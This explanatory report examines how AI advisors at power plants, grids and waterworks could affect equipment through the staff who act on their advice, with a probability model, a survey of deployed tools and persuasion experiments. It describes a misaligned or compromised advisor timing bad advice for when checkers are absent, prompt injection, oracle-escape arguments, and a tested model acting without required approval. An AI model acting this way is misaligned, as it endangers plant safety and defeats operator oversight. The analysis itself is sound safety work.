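# How an AI without actuators could steer physical infrastructure through its human operators

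## How can an AI that controls nothing change what a plant does?

An AI advisor gives staff information or recommendations but cannot operate equipment itself. Staff at power stations, electricity grids and waterworks can consult one about maintenance, planning or a live fault. Because people act on what they read, an advisor can change what a plant does without being connected to any valve or breaker. AI safety shares two questions about this risk with the older fields of operator error and insider threat research: how serious it is, and whether controls built for people reduce it.

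In a hypothetical case, a pump at a waterworks raises a high-temperature alarm during the night. The maintenance engineer asks a language model with access to the repair records what the alarm means. The model replies that the sensor has a known fault and the reading is false, but the bearing really is hot. The engineer closes the ticket and tells the control room to disregard the alarm until a new sensor arrives, and the pump runs until the bearing fails. The model sent no commands, and nobody at the plant exceeded their authority.

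### The equipment and the people with authority over it

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. The 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute, describes the basic unit of OT as a control loop. A sensor measures a quantity such as the pressure in a pipe. A controller compares the measurement with a target (the set point) and sends a command to an actuator, the device that changes the physical process, such as a valve, a breaker, a pump or, in a reactor, a control rod drive. Each cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. Operators supervise these loops, usually from a control room, where they watch displays, choose set points and adjust the controllers.

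In a typical monitoring system, according to NIST, the sensors are not connected directly to the actuators. Their readings go to a station where a person analyses them. In one of NIST's examples, a sensor detects high temperature in a server room, and control-centre staff switch on an extra air-conditioning unit. The staff are the only link between the sensor and the air conditioning, so an AI advisor that changes how they interpret the temperature can affect whether they switch the unit on.

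An operator is a person with authority to control or directly supervise a physical process. The engineer in the pump example may not be one, since plants divide the authority to order, approve and carry out an action. The US federal rule in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, as it stood in July 2026, bars people without an operator's licence from manipulating a commercial reactor's controls, apart from listed exceptions. The eCFR defines controls as mechanisms that directly affect the reactor's reactivity or power level. In an emergency, the plant may depart from its licence conditions only if a senior or generally licensed operator approves the departure first.

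An older US Department of Energy standard, *Authority to Operate Equipment* (1993), is less strict. It puts the shift manager in charge of the whole plant but allows some minor work without notifying the control room, as long as the operations manager has defined that work beforehand. None of these schemes includes a role for an AI advisor, so it can influence the plant only through the authority of the person who acts on its advice.

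### From advice to physical effect

Wrong advice has a physical effect only if six things happen: the advisor gives the advice, someone believes it, that person chooses to act on it, whoever has authority permits the action, someone carries it out, and nothing blocks the result.

Bad advice is easiest to stop before anyone reads it. Developers can test the model, and a plant can bar staff from asking it certain questions. For example, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, say in guidance on AI in OT written with partner agencies that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". But it is hard to know which decisions those are, and the engineer with the pump alarm probably thought the question was about paperwork.

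Next, the operator has to believe the AI. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other available information. It leads to commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's wrong recommendation despite contradictory information or without checking, and to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. Closing the ticket on the pump is a commission error. The rates of such errors vary and have to be measured by experiment. A second source of evidence can stop this step, and here walking to the pump to inspect it would have exposed the error. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training teams to check AI output against alternative sensors, among which they include the human senses.

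An operator can believe an AI's diagnosis and still choose a different response, for instance because an inspection is much cheaper than a new pump. How the AI presents its output can affect that choice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a grid tool that sets out evidence for and against a range of options, whereas a more ordinary tool would offer one recommendation to accept or reject. The design is meant to keep operators using their own expertise. Advice can also change what a plant does without being believed, because people sometimes follow advice they doubt when time is short or when departing from it means writing a justification.

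Most formal controls apply to permission. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest that plants put an advisor's recommendations through their existing change-management process, so that they get the same review as an engineer's own proposals. For sensitive actions, a plant may also apply a two-person rule, which requires two qualified people to take part in or watch the action. Independent verification is stricter because the second person must check from separate evidence, not from the first person's conclusion. Both arrangements weaken with dependence, the degree to which one person's error makes the same error by a second person more likely. Dependence is an obvious concern when two engineers ask the same assistant the same question.

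The recipient of an order can also refuse it. *Reliability Coordination*, a standard from NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid, requires companies to follow a coordinator's operating instructions unless they physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements.

Most of these safeguards don't apply to the pump example, because approval procedures mainly cover actions, and there may be no form for anyone to sign when a pump is left running. The nearest safeguard is the duty to report abnormalities promptly to operating personnel and their supervisors, which DOE (2026) requires in its order on the conduct of operations. But an engineer who has just read that the alarm is false may see no abnormality to report, or may report it as a bad sensor.

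Someone then has to carry out the action. On a grid, the person who orders a switching operation and the person who performs it may be many miles apart. At SnoPUD, a public utility in Washington State, the *Communications* rules require the system operator to give the order directly to the employee in charge of the switch. The two identify themselves and use a three-part exchange in which the receiver repeats the message back. FERC's *Communications Reliability Standards*, a 2015 rule from the US energy regulator, approved grid standards that require the same practice. Repeating the order back catches mishearing, but a wrong order that both people hear correctly goes through unless the person at the switch sees something inconsistent with it.

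Finally, the equipment may not allow it. An interlock is a device or logic that blocks an unsafe action or forces a safe state, whatever the operator intends. An interlock that stops the pump at high temperature would save the bearing, unless someone has disabled it, thinking its sensor was faulty.

### Putting numbers on the chain

Write $G$ for the advisor giving the wrong advice, $B$ for someone believing it, $C$ for choosing to act on it, $A$ for the authorisation, $X$ for the execution and $N$ for nothing blocking the result. The probability that the advice ends in a physical effect by this path is

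$$P(G)\,P(B\mid G)\,P(C\mid G,B)\,P(A\mid G,B,C)\,P(X\mid G,B,C,A)\,P(N\mid G,B,C,A,X)$$

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds whether or not the steps influence one another, because each factor is conditional on everything before it. The product measures how often bad advice precedes harm, which is somewhat more often than it causes harm, because the staff would sometimes have made the same mistake unaided.

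This example uses invented numbers and counts only occasions on which the advisor has already given wrong advice, so $P(G)=1$. Suppose the listener believes the advice half the time. If the listener believes it, the chance that they choose to act and get permission is 0.3. If they do, the chance that someone carries out the action and nothing blocks it is 0.2. Each attempt then succeeds with probability $0.5\times0.3\times0.2=0.03$. Over fifty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.97^{50}$, or about 0.78, even though each defence stops at least half of what reaches it.

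The attempts are not independent, as that calculation assumes, because earlier advice affects how staff treat later advice. An assistant that has been right about a hundred sensors gets less scrutiny on the next one. If the chance that staff believe it rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the chance of success within fifty attempts rises to 0.94. Suspicion has the opposite effect. If each failed attempt carries a one-in-five chance that staff notice the error and switch the assistant off, the total chance of success levels off at about 0.13, however many attempts the assistant could otherwise have made.

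Barriers can also make the outcomes of repeated attempts dependent on one another, and this dependence is easier to overlook. If the 0.2 describes plants rather than attempts, one plant in five has no working barrier against this particular action, and the barrier at the other four always holds. A single attempt at a randomly chosen plant still succeeds with probability 0.03. But the probability that at least one of fifty attempts at that plant succeeds is only about 0.20, because repetition doesn't help at four plants in five. The same starting figure of 0.03 can therefore lead to a probability anywhere from 0.13 to 0.94, depending on how the outcomes of the attempts are related. Anyone who gives a single number for this risk should say what relationship they assumed.

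The formula treats each piece of advice as a complete attempt, but *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that a series of answers may be dangerous in combination even if each is safe on its own. Reviewers who check each recommendation separately would miss this danger.

### Mistaken, compromised and misaligned advisors

The numbers also depend on why the advice is wrong. The advisor may simply be mistaken. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, a language model can fabricate a plausible but false answer, the training data can be poor, and a model can lose accuracy as the plant changes. These errors happen whether or not anyone is checking that day. The most direct evidence on them comes from experiments on automation bias and from past cases of operators misled by faulty instruments.

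A compromised advisor gives wrong advice because an outsider has tampered with it. The outsider may alter its data or the model itself, or may use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the model will read. This is close to social engineering, the practice of deceiving or pressuring people into giving access or taking an action, but carried out through the advisor. Security specialists define an insider as someone whose authorised access, authority or knowledge could be used to harm the organisation. An unwitting insider causes harm without knowing it, often because someone has deceived them, and the engineer would fit this description. Past cyber incidents and cases of deceived employees are therefore relevant. A personnel reliability programme (screening and continuing observation of people in sensitive posts, with power to remove them) may find little wrong with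 the engineer, who has no hidden grievance or loyalty.

A misaligned advisor is a model that pursues an aim its users do not share. The evidence for this case is more indirect, coming from laboratory tests of model behavior, theoretical argument, and an analogy of uncertain value to malicious human insiders. Unlike an advisor that simply makes mistakes, a misaligned one could choose when to give bad advice. It could give good advice for months and then bad advice when the usual checker is away, which would raise several factors in the formula together. An outsider who controls an advisor could do the same if they knew the plant equally well.

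The engineer reads the same sentence about the same sensor in all three cases, so experiments on whether people follow wrong advice are relevant to each. Experiments that use arbitrary errors probably understate how often people would follow errors that a person or an AI had chosen for their plausibility. Taking a temperature reading by hand is an equally good defense in all three cases.

### Fast routes and slow routes

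An AI's advice can affect equipment within minutes, through an operator's live decision, or over months, through maintenance schedules, written procedures, plans and training. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe this range of timescales in air traffic management, where planning starts years before a flight and control continues until it lands. Some flow planning happens up to seven days ahead, so people have ample time to review automated recommendations. Grid and rail staff, by contrast, often have to choose among a great many possible measures in real time.

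The slow routes allow more checking by more people, but they are not necessarily safer. A bad live decision tends to show its effects while the operator is still watching, whereas a wrong limit in a written procedure can remain for years and affect people who never consulted the advisor. Once a plant has approved the procedure, operators mostly assume that it is correct and that they may follow it, so the initial review is the only chance for most of the chain's safeguards to catch the error.

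Language models also belong mostly to the slow routes at present, judging by where CISA and ASD's ACSC place them. The agencies put predictive models in the layers nearest the equipment and language models typically in the business networks above, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. Their fictional worked example is a system that predicts generator failures thirty days ahead, and the risk they list is that staff replace equipment too early. The opposite error is the same omission error on a timescale of weeks, in which the system fails to predict a failure that nobody else is looking for any more.

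### The oracle argument, and the reply that a listener can refuse

The concern that an AI could act through people came out of work on systems much more powerful than a maintenance assistant. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined whether a superintelligent system could be kept safe as an Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. They concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. Armstrong (2013) attributed the difficulty to people, who remain open to traps and social engineering or may simply come to depend on the oracle. Armstrong still judged oracles strictly safer than AIs that can act freely.

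Armstrong and O'Rourke later formalised the argument in a small model. The oracle chooses one output from a list, and at least one output on the list would eventually lead to its release from confinement. Release earns the highest possible reward, so a reward-maximising oracle picks such an output. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assumed the worst case, reasoning that a design that is safe against an arbitrarily intelligent oracle is safe against weaker ones. They concede that nobody knows how easily an oracle's answers can manipulate people or what precautions users would take, but they mention informal role-plays in which a person playing the oracle persuaded a supervisor to release it surprisingly often. These role-plays are weak evidence about a control room, where the supervisor has colleagues, procedures and a licence to lose.

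Operators can refuse the AI's advice. This is a good objection to the model as it stands, which assumes that some output works. In a plant with a sound interlock, there may be no output that works for the action in question. But staff who refuse everything get no use from an advisor, so they have to refuse selectively, and for that they need a way of recognising bad advice that comes from outside the advice.

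One remedy Armstrong and O'Rourke propose is a counterfactual oracle. It earns reward only on rare occasions when nobody sees its answer and an automatic system scores the answer against what then happens, so it gains nothing by influencing its readers. This is useful for maintenance because the oracle forecasts what the pump will do if nobody reads the forecast, which is what an engineer wants to know. The drawback is that a genuine warning occasionally goes unread. Another remedy, their low-bandwidth oracle, can only pick from a short list of permitted answers, in the extreme case yes or no. A one-word answer is unlikely to persuade anyone to release an AI, but in the pump example, a wrong "no" to the question of whether the alarm was real was enough to ruin the bearing.

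## Where do AI advisors already reach the staff of critical infrastructure?

As of late 2026, nuclear engineers and maintenance teams use AI advisors to search documents and prepare repairs, and power companies use AI to forecast demand and plan inspections. Some tools advise control-room operators during live events, but most public examples of these are research prototypes or plans. A deployed product can mislead staff across a company, while a pilot can mislead only the group trying it, and a research prototype usually has no users outside its tests.

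### From document search at Diablo Canyon to NIVA

In November 2024 the startup Atomic Canyon announced that it was installing a document search tool, Neutron Enterprise, at Diablo Canyon, California's only remaining nuclear power plant. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which runs the plant, called it the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant. A PG&E vice president told The Markup in April 2025 (*For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used*) that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures, roughly the work of seven full-time employees. The first users searched only public regulatory documents. PG&E planned to add the plant's own instructions and reports later in 2025, on computers with no cloud access.

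Atomic Canyon trained its search models, called FERMI, on about 53 million pages from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The models match passages by meaning, so a search about an overheating bearing can find a report that describes the same fault in other words. The software can then summarise the passages it retrieves. An answer can therefore be wrong because the search missed the relevant passage or because the summary misstated it.

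Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, told The Markup that using AI for search carries little risk, because a worker who doesn't find the answer can go back to searching the old way. That fallback works when the worker can tell that the search has failed. If the AI returns four of the five relevant reports, the worker has no obvious reason to look for the fifth, and overlooking it is an omission error.

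The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) extended the idea from one plant to the whole US nuclear fleet. Atomic Canyon launched it in August 2026 after a six-month pilot, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). The Nuclear Energy Institute, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) helped to develop it. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a slide deck for an NRC symposium, lists INPO as sponsor, EPRI as project manager and five power companies as members of the oversight committee.

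NIVA has two parts. The Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The Operating Experience Assistant searches records of past events and answers questions about the results. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool — with Nvidia backing* reports that NIVA also draws on proprietary material such as operating records and corrective procedures for equipment. An engineer who doubts a temperature alarm could ask the first assistant what the rules require and the second whether the same type of sensor has read high at other plants. The second answer would be close to a diagnosis, even though NIVA is a search tool.

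A third assistant is explicitly meant to help with diagnosis. Austin says it will provide AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions. In March, Austin scheduled the module for the second quarter of 2026, but at the August launch it was still in development, with a pilot planned for later in the year. NEI Magazine, a trade title unconnected with the institute, reports that the assistant will suggest likely failure points and take plant operators through technical problems step by step. Each suggestion will carry citations so that engineers can check it against plant records before acting on it, though the citations won't show which records the assistant missed.

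The number of people who use these tools is harder to establish. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, as reporting that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI that year and that most had accepted. This figure covers AI tools in general. The best-documented early adopter of NIVA is Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors at 12 plants. These figures count reactors and plants, so they don't show how many staff use the software.

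The magazine also reports that NIVA and its competitor Nuclearn "report to humans" and stay well away from plant operations, but Atomic Canyon says NIVA brings AI into "everyday operational use". Both can be true, because "operations" can mean handling the controls or the daily work of running a plant. Lauderdale told The Markup there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant at that point, and that he didn't expect AI to run any nuclear plant "for a very long time". PG&E likewise called its tool a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker".

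These assurances are about who makes the decision and don't address how much an advisor can affect it. The range of questions put to advisors is also growing. Tamara Kneese of the nonprofit Data & Society told The Markup in 2025 that she doubted generative AI at a nuclear plant would stop at one narrow task. A state-appointed safety committee had reported no safety concerns about the Diablo Canyon tool, but the tool it examined was for searching documents. The industry has since made plans to use AI for diagnosing equipment.

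### Maintenance, fuel and training at nuclear plants

Other nuclear companies already use AI for work that leads directly to repairs. The American Nuclear Society article *AI at work* reports that maintenance teams at Southern Nuclear use assistants built on Microsoft's Copilot to prepare work packages and troubleshoot equipment. One of the assistants supplies references for safety inspections on the plant floor. The people who read the answers also plan and do the work, so a wrong answer passes through fewer steps before it could affect equipment than one given to a licensing department.

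*Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations* (Oxford, 2025) credits Nuclearn's language model with solving a long-standing problem with an auxiliary feedwater pump at a Texas nuclear plant. Such pumps supply cooling water when the normal supply fails. The account is promotional, and engineers presumably tested the model's answer before relying on it. Even so, it describes a language model that influenced the repair of safety equipment without being connected to that equipment.

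Verdantix's *Nuclear's Comeback Needs A Two-Way Power Exchange With AI* reports that Constellation has used AI to detect sensor drift, a gradual error in an instrument's readings. Staff learn from its output which instruments to distrust. The engineer in the pump example got that judgement wrong, and good drift detection would have helped. But if the AI flags a healthy sensor, it gives staff a technical reason to discount a true reading.

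Among AI advisors, software that optimises the arrangement of fuel in a reactor core has the longest record. The consultancy ScottMadden reports that companies have used it across their reactor fleets for several operating cycles, with publicly documented fuel savings. Fuel engineers have months to check a proposed arrangement before anyone loads it.

AI is also entering the simulators in which operators train. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* describes a collaboration that Nuclearn and the simulator maker GSE Solutions announced in October 2026. GSE plans to give instructors tools that write training scenarios from plain-language requests, summarise a crew's performance, create quizzes and explain the plant's physics during a session. Nuclearn separately plans to use simulator data to build decision support for operators and a way to test engineering changes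 before a plant makes them.

These products have been announced, but there are no published results from their use. An AI's influence through the instructor tools could be very slow, because a trainee who learns a wrong explanation of why pressure rises may apply it years later, in a control room with no AI in it. An instructor who knows the plant could catch the mistake in class, and a simulator that models the physics correctly would sometimes produce results that contradict it.

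### Forecasts and dispatch on the grid

Grid companies have to match generation to demand continuously, so they forecast demand and decide in advance which power stations to have ready. If a forecast is too low, they can be short of generation the next day. They later decide how much each station should produce, which is called dispatch. In *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, Larson (2026) reports that AI saved those two US power companies $20 million by optimising dispatch and up to $100,000 an hour through forecasting. Savings that large suggest that the AI's output changes what power stations do.

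A dispatch tool counts as an AI advisor if a dispatcher reviews its schedules and can reject them, and as automation if the schedules go straight to the generators' controllers. In practice the difference can be small, because a dispatcher who approves every schedule provides little check on the tool.

Other utilities use AI to decide where to send people. Con Edison, which serves New York City, uses it for inspections, mapping and early detection of equipment problems. The New York Power Authority analyses drone images to manage vegetation. National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to find capacity for connecting large customers. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* describes all of these uses. In each case, the output probably goes to planners, engineers or field crews, who have days or longer to check it.

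Fewer products are aimed at control-room operators. A sponsored item in POWER Magazine's *POWERnews* (2026) promotes the Ovation Virtual Advisor, which its vendor says helps operators at gas-fired power stations analyse alarms quickly and start the plant faster. The advertisement shows that a vendor is selling advice for live decisions, but it is poor evidence of how well the product works or how many stations use it.

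The US Department of Energy is funding more AI tools for the power grid through the Genesis Mission, its programme for applying AI to science and energy. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the programme funds tools to manage grid operations, support operators in real time and speed up interconnection studies, which assess whether a new power station or large customer can connect safely. Interconnection studies are planning work, but real-time support would give operators advice they had only minutes to use.

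### A research assistant for a transmission control room

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) is the most detailed public account of such a tool. The researchers built an assistant for operators of a high-voltage transmission grid and tested it on a digital twin (a computer model fed with measurements) of the Greek network. The twin has 35 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads meet, and 46 lines.

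An operator types a question, such as whether any voltages were outside their limits at a given hour. The language model can only request one of nine approved tools or give a final answer. A separate program, called the governance layer, checks each request and rejects unknown tools or invalid inputs. If the request passes, conventional software retrieves the measurements or calculates the power flows. The governance layer also stops the exchange after a fixed number of steps, five by default.

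The governance layer also controls the numbers in the language model's answers. It turns each result into a labelled fact with a value, unit and time. The model has to refer to the fact by its label, and the layer then fills in the value. If the model writes a number of its own, the layer withholds the answer and shows a plain summary of the results. If more than half the expected measurements are missing, the operator gets a warning about incomplete data.

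In 590 test runs with the main language model, the assistant completed 93.7% of its tasks. The software layer around the model enforced its rules on tools, step limits, approvals and numbers in every run. It also did so in a separate set of 1,416 runs across four language models, which included attempts to trick the assistant. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the layer, the same model went ahead without permission in all 45 runs that required approval, and the underlying results supported the numbers in only 39.2% of its answers. The improvement therefore came from the layer.

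However, a correctly copied number can still be wrong about the grid. The test system divides the measured total demand equally among the grid model's 20 loads, whereas real demand is uneven. The paper therefore assesses physical validity separately. The language model also still writes the commentary around the numbers, so an operator could read an accurate voltage next to a bad explanation of it.

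The approval step applies to three of the assistant's nine tools, one that simulates losing a power line and two that start forecasts. None of the nine operates a breaker. The operator approves only calculations, and nothing in the assistant checks what the operator then decides to do about the grid. The benchmark scores the assistant's answers and its compliance with the rules, so it doesn't measure whether operators make better decisions with it.

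Even so, the design is stricter than its predecessors, judging by their descriptions. Mylonas and colleagues compared it with seven earlier systems and found no description of a mandatory human approval step, although eGridGPT's included a process for human validation. Some of the seven had run only on standard test cases or a synthetic grid. In nuclear power, also as research, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory have combined a diagnostic program called PRO-AID with generative AI to explain faults to operators, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*.

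### New York asks its utilities what they use

Most of this information comes from companies that chose to publish it. New York's Public Service Commission has tried to get a fuller list. On 17 September 2026 it ordered electric, gas and water utilities to report every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, along with their policies for managing it. Utilities must then report twice a year and state whether each system is generative AI or classical machine learning, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The order defines AI to include systems that make recommendations, so it covers advisors as well as automatic control.

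*New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports the commission's concern that utilities increasingly use AI for basic, day-to-day tasks although the systems are vulnerable to hallucinations, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". "Dependency" in the headline seems to mean a company's reliance on AI to get its work done. This differs from dependence between two checkers, though a utility whose staff all consult the same system could have both problems.

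The audit order starts with an inventory, and the commission will then compare the utilities' procedures with accepted frameworks for AI governance, which is different from testing the systems. The audit could show which departments receive AI advice, but not how often they follow it.

The inventories could be especially useful for water and gas, because the tools named in the public accounts above are almost all in electricity and nuclear power. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service as typical uses, none of them specific to waterworks. The lack of named examples is weak evidence of how common AI advisors are at water and gas plants. The order applies to utilities, so it does not cover chemical plants.

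### Does most of the influence take the slow route?

The table sorts the main tools by how soon their advice could affect equipment. Some entries for who reads the advice are inferences from what the tool does.

| Tool | Stage in late 2026 | Main readers | Decisions it can affect | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIVA's two launched assistants | Deployed | Engineers and other plant staff | Reading of rules, lessons from past faults | Mostly slow |
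| NIVA's troubleshooting assistant | Pilot planned | Engineers and operators | Diagnosis and repair | Either |
| Southern Nuclear's assistants | Deployed | Maintenance teams | Work packages, troubleshooting | Mostly slow |
| Core optimisation | Deployed | Fuel engineers | Arrangement of fuel | Slow |
| AI in training simulators | Announced | Instructors and trainees | What operators learn | Slow |
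| Demand forecasting | Deployed | Grid schedulers | Which power stations to have ready | Hours to days |
| Dispatch optimisation | Deployed | Dispatchers | Output of each power station | Fast |
| Ovation Virtual Advisor | On sale | Power-station operators | Response to alarms, start-up | Fast |
| Greek grid assistant | Research prototype | Transmission operators | Response to grid problems | Fast |
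| Argonne's diagnostic assistant | Research prototype | Reactor operators | Response to faults | Fast |

The evidence suggests that language models currently influence staff mostly through documents, maintenance and planning. Deployed models mainly search records and help prepare work, while models designed for live decisions are mostly prototypes or plans. This fits guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, which describes language models as typically used in business networks.

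The claim is weaker for AI as a whole, because forecasting and dispatch tools can affect power stations every day. One dispatch tool may change more physical output than a dozen document assistants, so counting products doesn't measure influence. Nobody has published a count of the decisions each tool changed.

Document search can also become a fast way for AI to reach staff. PG&E aimed to cut search times at Diablo Canyon from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*. A search that fast might be useful to someone responding to an alarm. ScottMadden argues that document search needs lighter controls than software that influences equipment reliability or engineering decisions. Lighter controls are reasonable when an engineer is looking up a form, but less so when the results include a claim that a sensor has a history of false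 alarms.

On the slow routes, staff may also struggle to trace a bad decision back to the advice behind it. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". If a bearing fails six months after an assistant recommended postponing its inspection, the maintenance record may show only the new date and the name of the engineer who approved it.

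## How readily do people act on wrong advice from a machine?

In experiments, the share of people who follow wrong advice from a machine ranges from 6% to 96%. It is lowest when people are confident in their own view and have already seen the machine proved wrong, and highest when neither is true. Most participants were students or online volunteers, some were clinicians, and very few were operators, so the results need adjusting before anyone applies them to a control room. The experiments concern two steps between advice and physical effect: whether someone believes the advice, and whether they choose to act on it.

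### Chatbots that were always, sometimes or never right

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn how far to rely on a chatbot. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the advisor was always a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false.

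In the first four discussions, the advisor built a track record of being right every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many participants changed their answer to agree with it.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each discussion. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, the always-right advisor persuaded 95% of them, the half-right one 80% and the never-right one 61%. About 40% would have switched by chance. Students were therefore less likely to follow an advisor they had seen fail four times in a row, but most still did. The second experiment was the same, but with 128 students and no feedback. The three advisors persuaded 90%, 88% and 89%, so their records made no difference.

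These students had little reason to resist, because they were unsure to begin with. The third experiment, with 420 students, made the advisor's task harder. The last question was the one each student had most confidently got right, with an average confidence of 95%, so the advisor always argued for a wrong answer. Among students who discussed the question but had received no feedback, the advisor that had always been wrong persuaded 48%, and the one that had been right four times persuaded 38%. This gap is not statistically significant, so it is evidence that students could not tell the two advisors apart, not that they preferred the worse one. With feedback, the advisor that had always been wrong persuaded 21%, and the other persuaded 67%.

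The most worrying number in the paper is the 67% of people with feedback who gave up a correct answer they were almost sure of because an advisor with a perfect record told them something false. Without feedback, an advisor with the same record persuaded only 38%. Feedback helped people learn to distrust an advisor that was regularly wrong, but it also seems to have made a good advisor more dangerous on the one occasion when it was wrong. The comparison comes from groups of about fifty people, and the equivalent figures for the first two experiments (95% and 90%) are too close together to add much. If the difference holds, feedback protects people well against an advisor that makes regular mistakes, but poorly against a compromised or misaligned one that gives bad advice only when it matters.

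Trust mostly started high and fell when people saw errors, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected it to grow with experience. In their fourth experiment, which recruited adults online and gave them all feedback, the language model won 83% of disagreements in the first discussion. With a perfect record, it won 90% by the last discussion, but this increase was not significant. An exploratory comparison that adjusted for how often the advice was true found a rise from 74% to 90%. Staff at a plant may therefore believe an AI assistant before it has built up a long record of being right.

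### What a conversation adds to a recommendation

Some students in the third experiment received only a single line stating the supposed answer. It persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% for the conversations. Older decision aids work more like the single line, since they display a result and can't respond to objections. Experiments on those aids may therefore underestimate how persuasive a language model would be in the same role.

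The fourth experiment compared the language model with human advisors who had the same instructions. Across all the discussions, the model persuaded people 83% of the time and the humans 65%. The humans were also much worse at defending falsehoods. On the last question, they persuaded 65% of people when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued against it. The model persuaded 78% and 63%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

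People mainly notice that an argument is false when they already know the answer. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that true claims had an advantage over false ones of about one percentage point when the listener was 50% confident, and about 17 points when the listener was 90% confident. An engineer who asks an assistant what an alarm means is probably unsure, and so closer to the 50% case. Confidence is also an unreliable guide, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, on questions the researchers chose to be difficult.

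When the model was defending a false answer, it conceded in 11% of the conversations in which the participant had initially disagreed with it, and in under 3% of those in which the participant had initially agreed. All of these concessions came from GPT-4.5, which was used in the first three experiments. The fourth used GPT-5, which conceded in none of 702 conversations, although the researchers had also dropped the questions that produced the most concessions.

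People who described themselves as knowledgeable about the subject were no harder to persuade, though those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder. The finding about knowledge is weak evidence about operators, because only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced" and a reactor operator knows a cooling system far better than a student knows physics.

In the first experiment's survey, students rated the never-right advisor 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% had just followed it, so a poor opinion of an assistant doesn't guarantee that people will disregard it. The students also could not tell whether the advisor had made mistakes or someone had told it to mislead them, rating the likelihood of these explanations at an average of 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, respectively. Plant staff who catch a misaligned or compromised advisor giving bad advice may well report it as an ordinary software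 fault.

The participants had no money or equipment at stake and spent less than an hour with the advisor. People might think harder about a pump they are responsible for, or less hard if it is four in the morning.

### When a plant would give feedback

The feedback in these experiments was immediate and certain. Plant operators get feedback almost as good on some advice. If an assistant says that opening a valve will lower the pressure, the operator opens it and watches the gauge. Operators soon stop listening to an assistant that is often wrong about valves.

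Much other advice is never tested. If an assistant recommends postponing an inspection by six months and nothing breaks, the advice looks good even if the part was close to failure. If it recommends replacing a healthy part, the new part works, and nobody learns that the old one would have worked too unless someone takes the old one apart. When something does break, there are usually several possible causes. Jones and colleagues make a similar point about career and financial advice, where the result comes late and depends on many things besides the advice.

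Staff who use language models for documents, maintenance and planning are therefore in roughly the same position as the students who had no feedback, for whom a record of four errors out of four made no difference. In the pump example, staff do eventually get feedback when the bearing is ruined, but the maintenance team may blame the bearing's age.

Unlike the students, an engineer at a plant can often find out whether the advice is right before acting on it, but someone has to go and check, by reading a second instrument or walking to the pump.

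### Does manipulation make advice more effective?

Jones and colleagues allowed their models to say false things but did not study manipulation separately. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied it in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, and distinguish it from rational persuasion, which offers evidence that the person can weigh.

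Nine studies with 10,101 participants covered three subjects (public policy, investment and health supplements) in each of three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants gave an initial view, then either talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read a set of cards whose arguments favoured one side. The model had a hidden goal in both versions of the conversation. In one version, it had instructions to use specific manipulative techniques, and in the other, it had instructions not to deceive anyone or invent facts. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for instance by giving up part of their payment.

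The table gives odds ratios comparing the model with the cards. A ratio of 1 means the model was no more effective than the cards, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the odds of the outcome.

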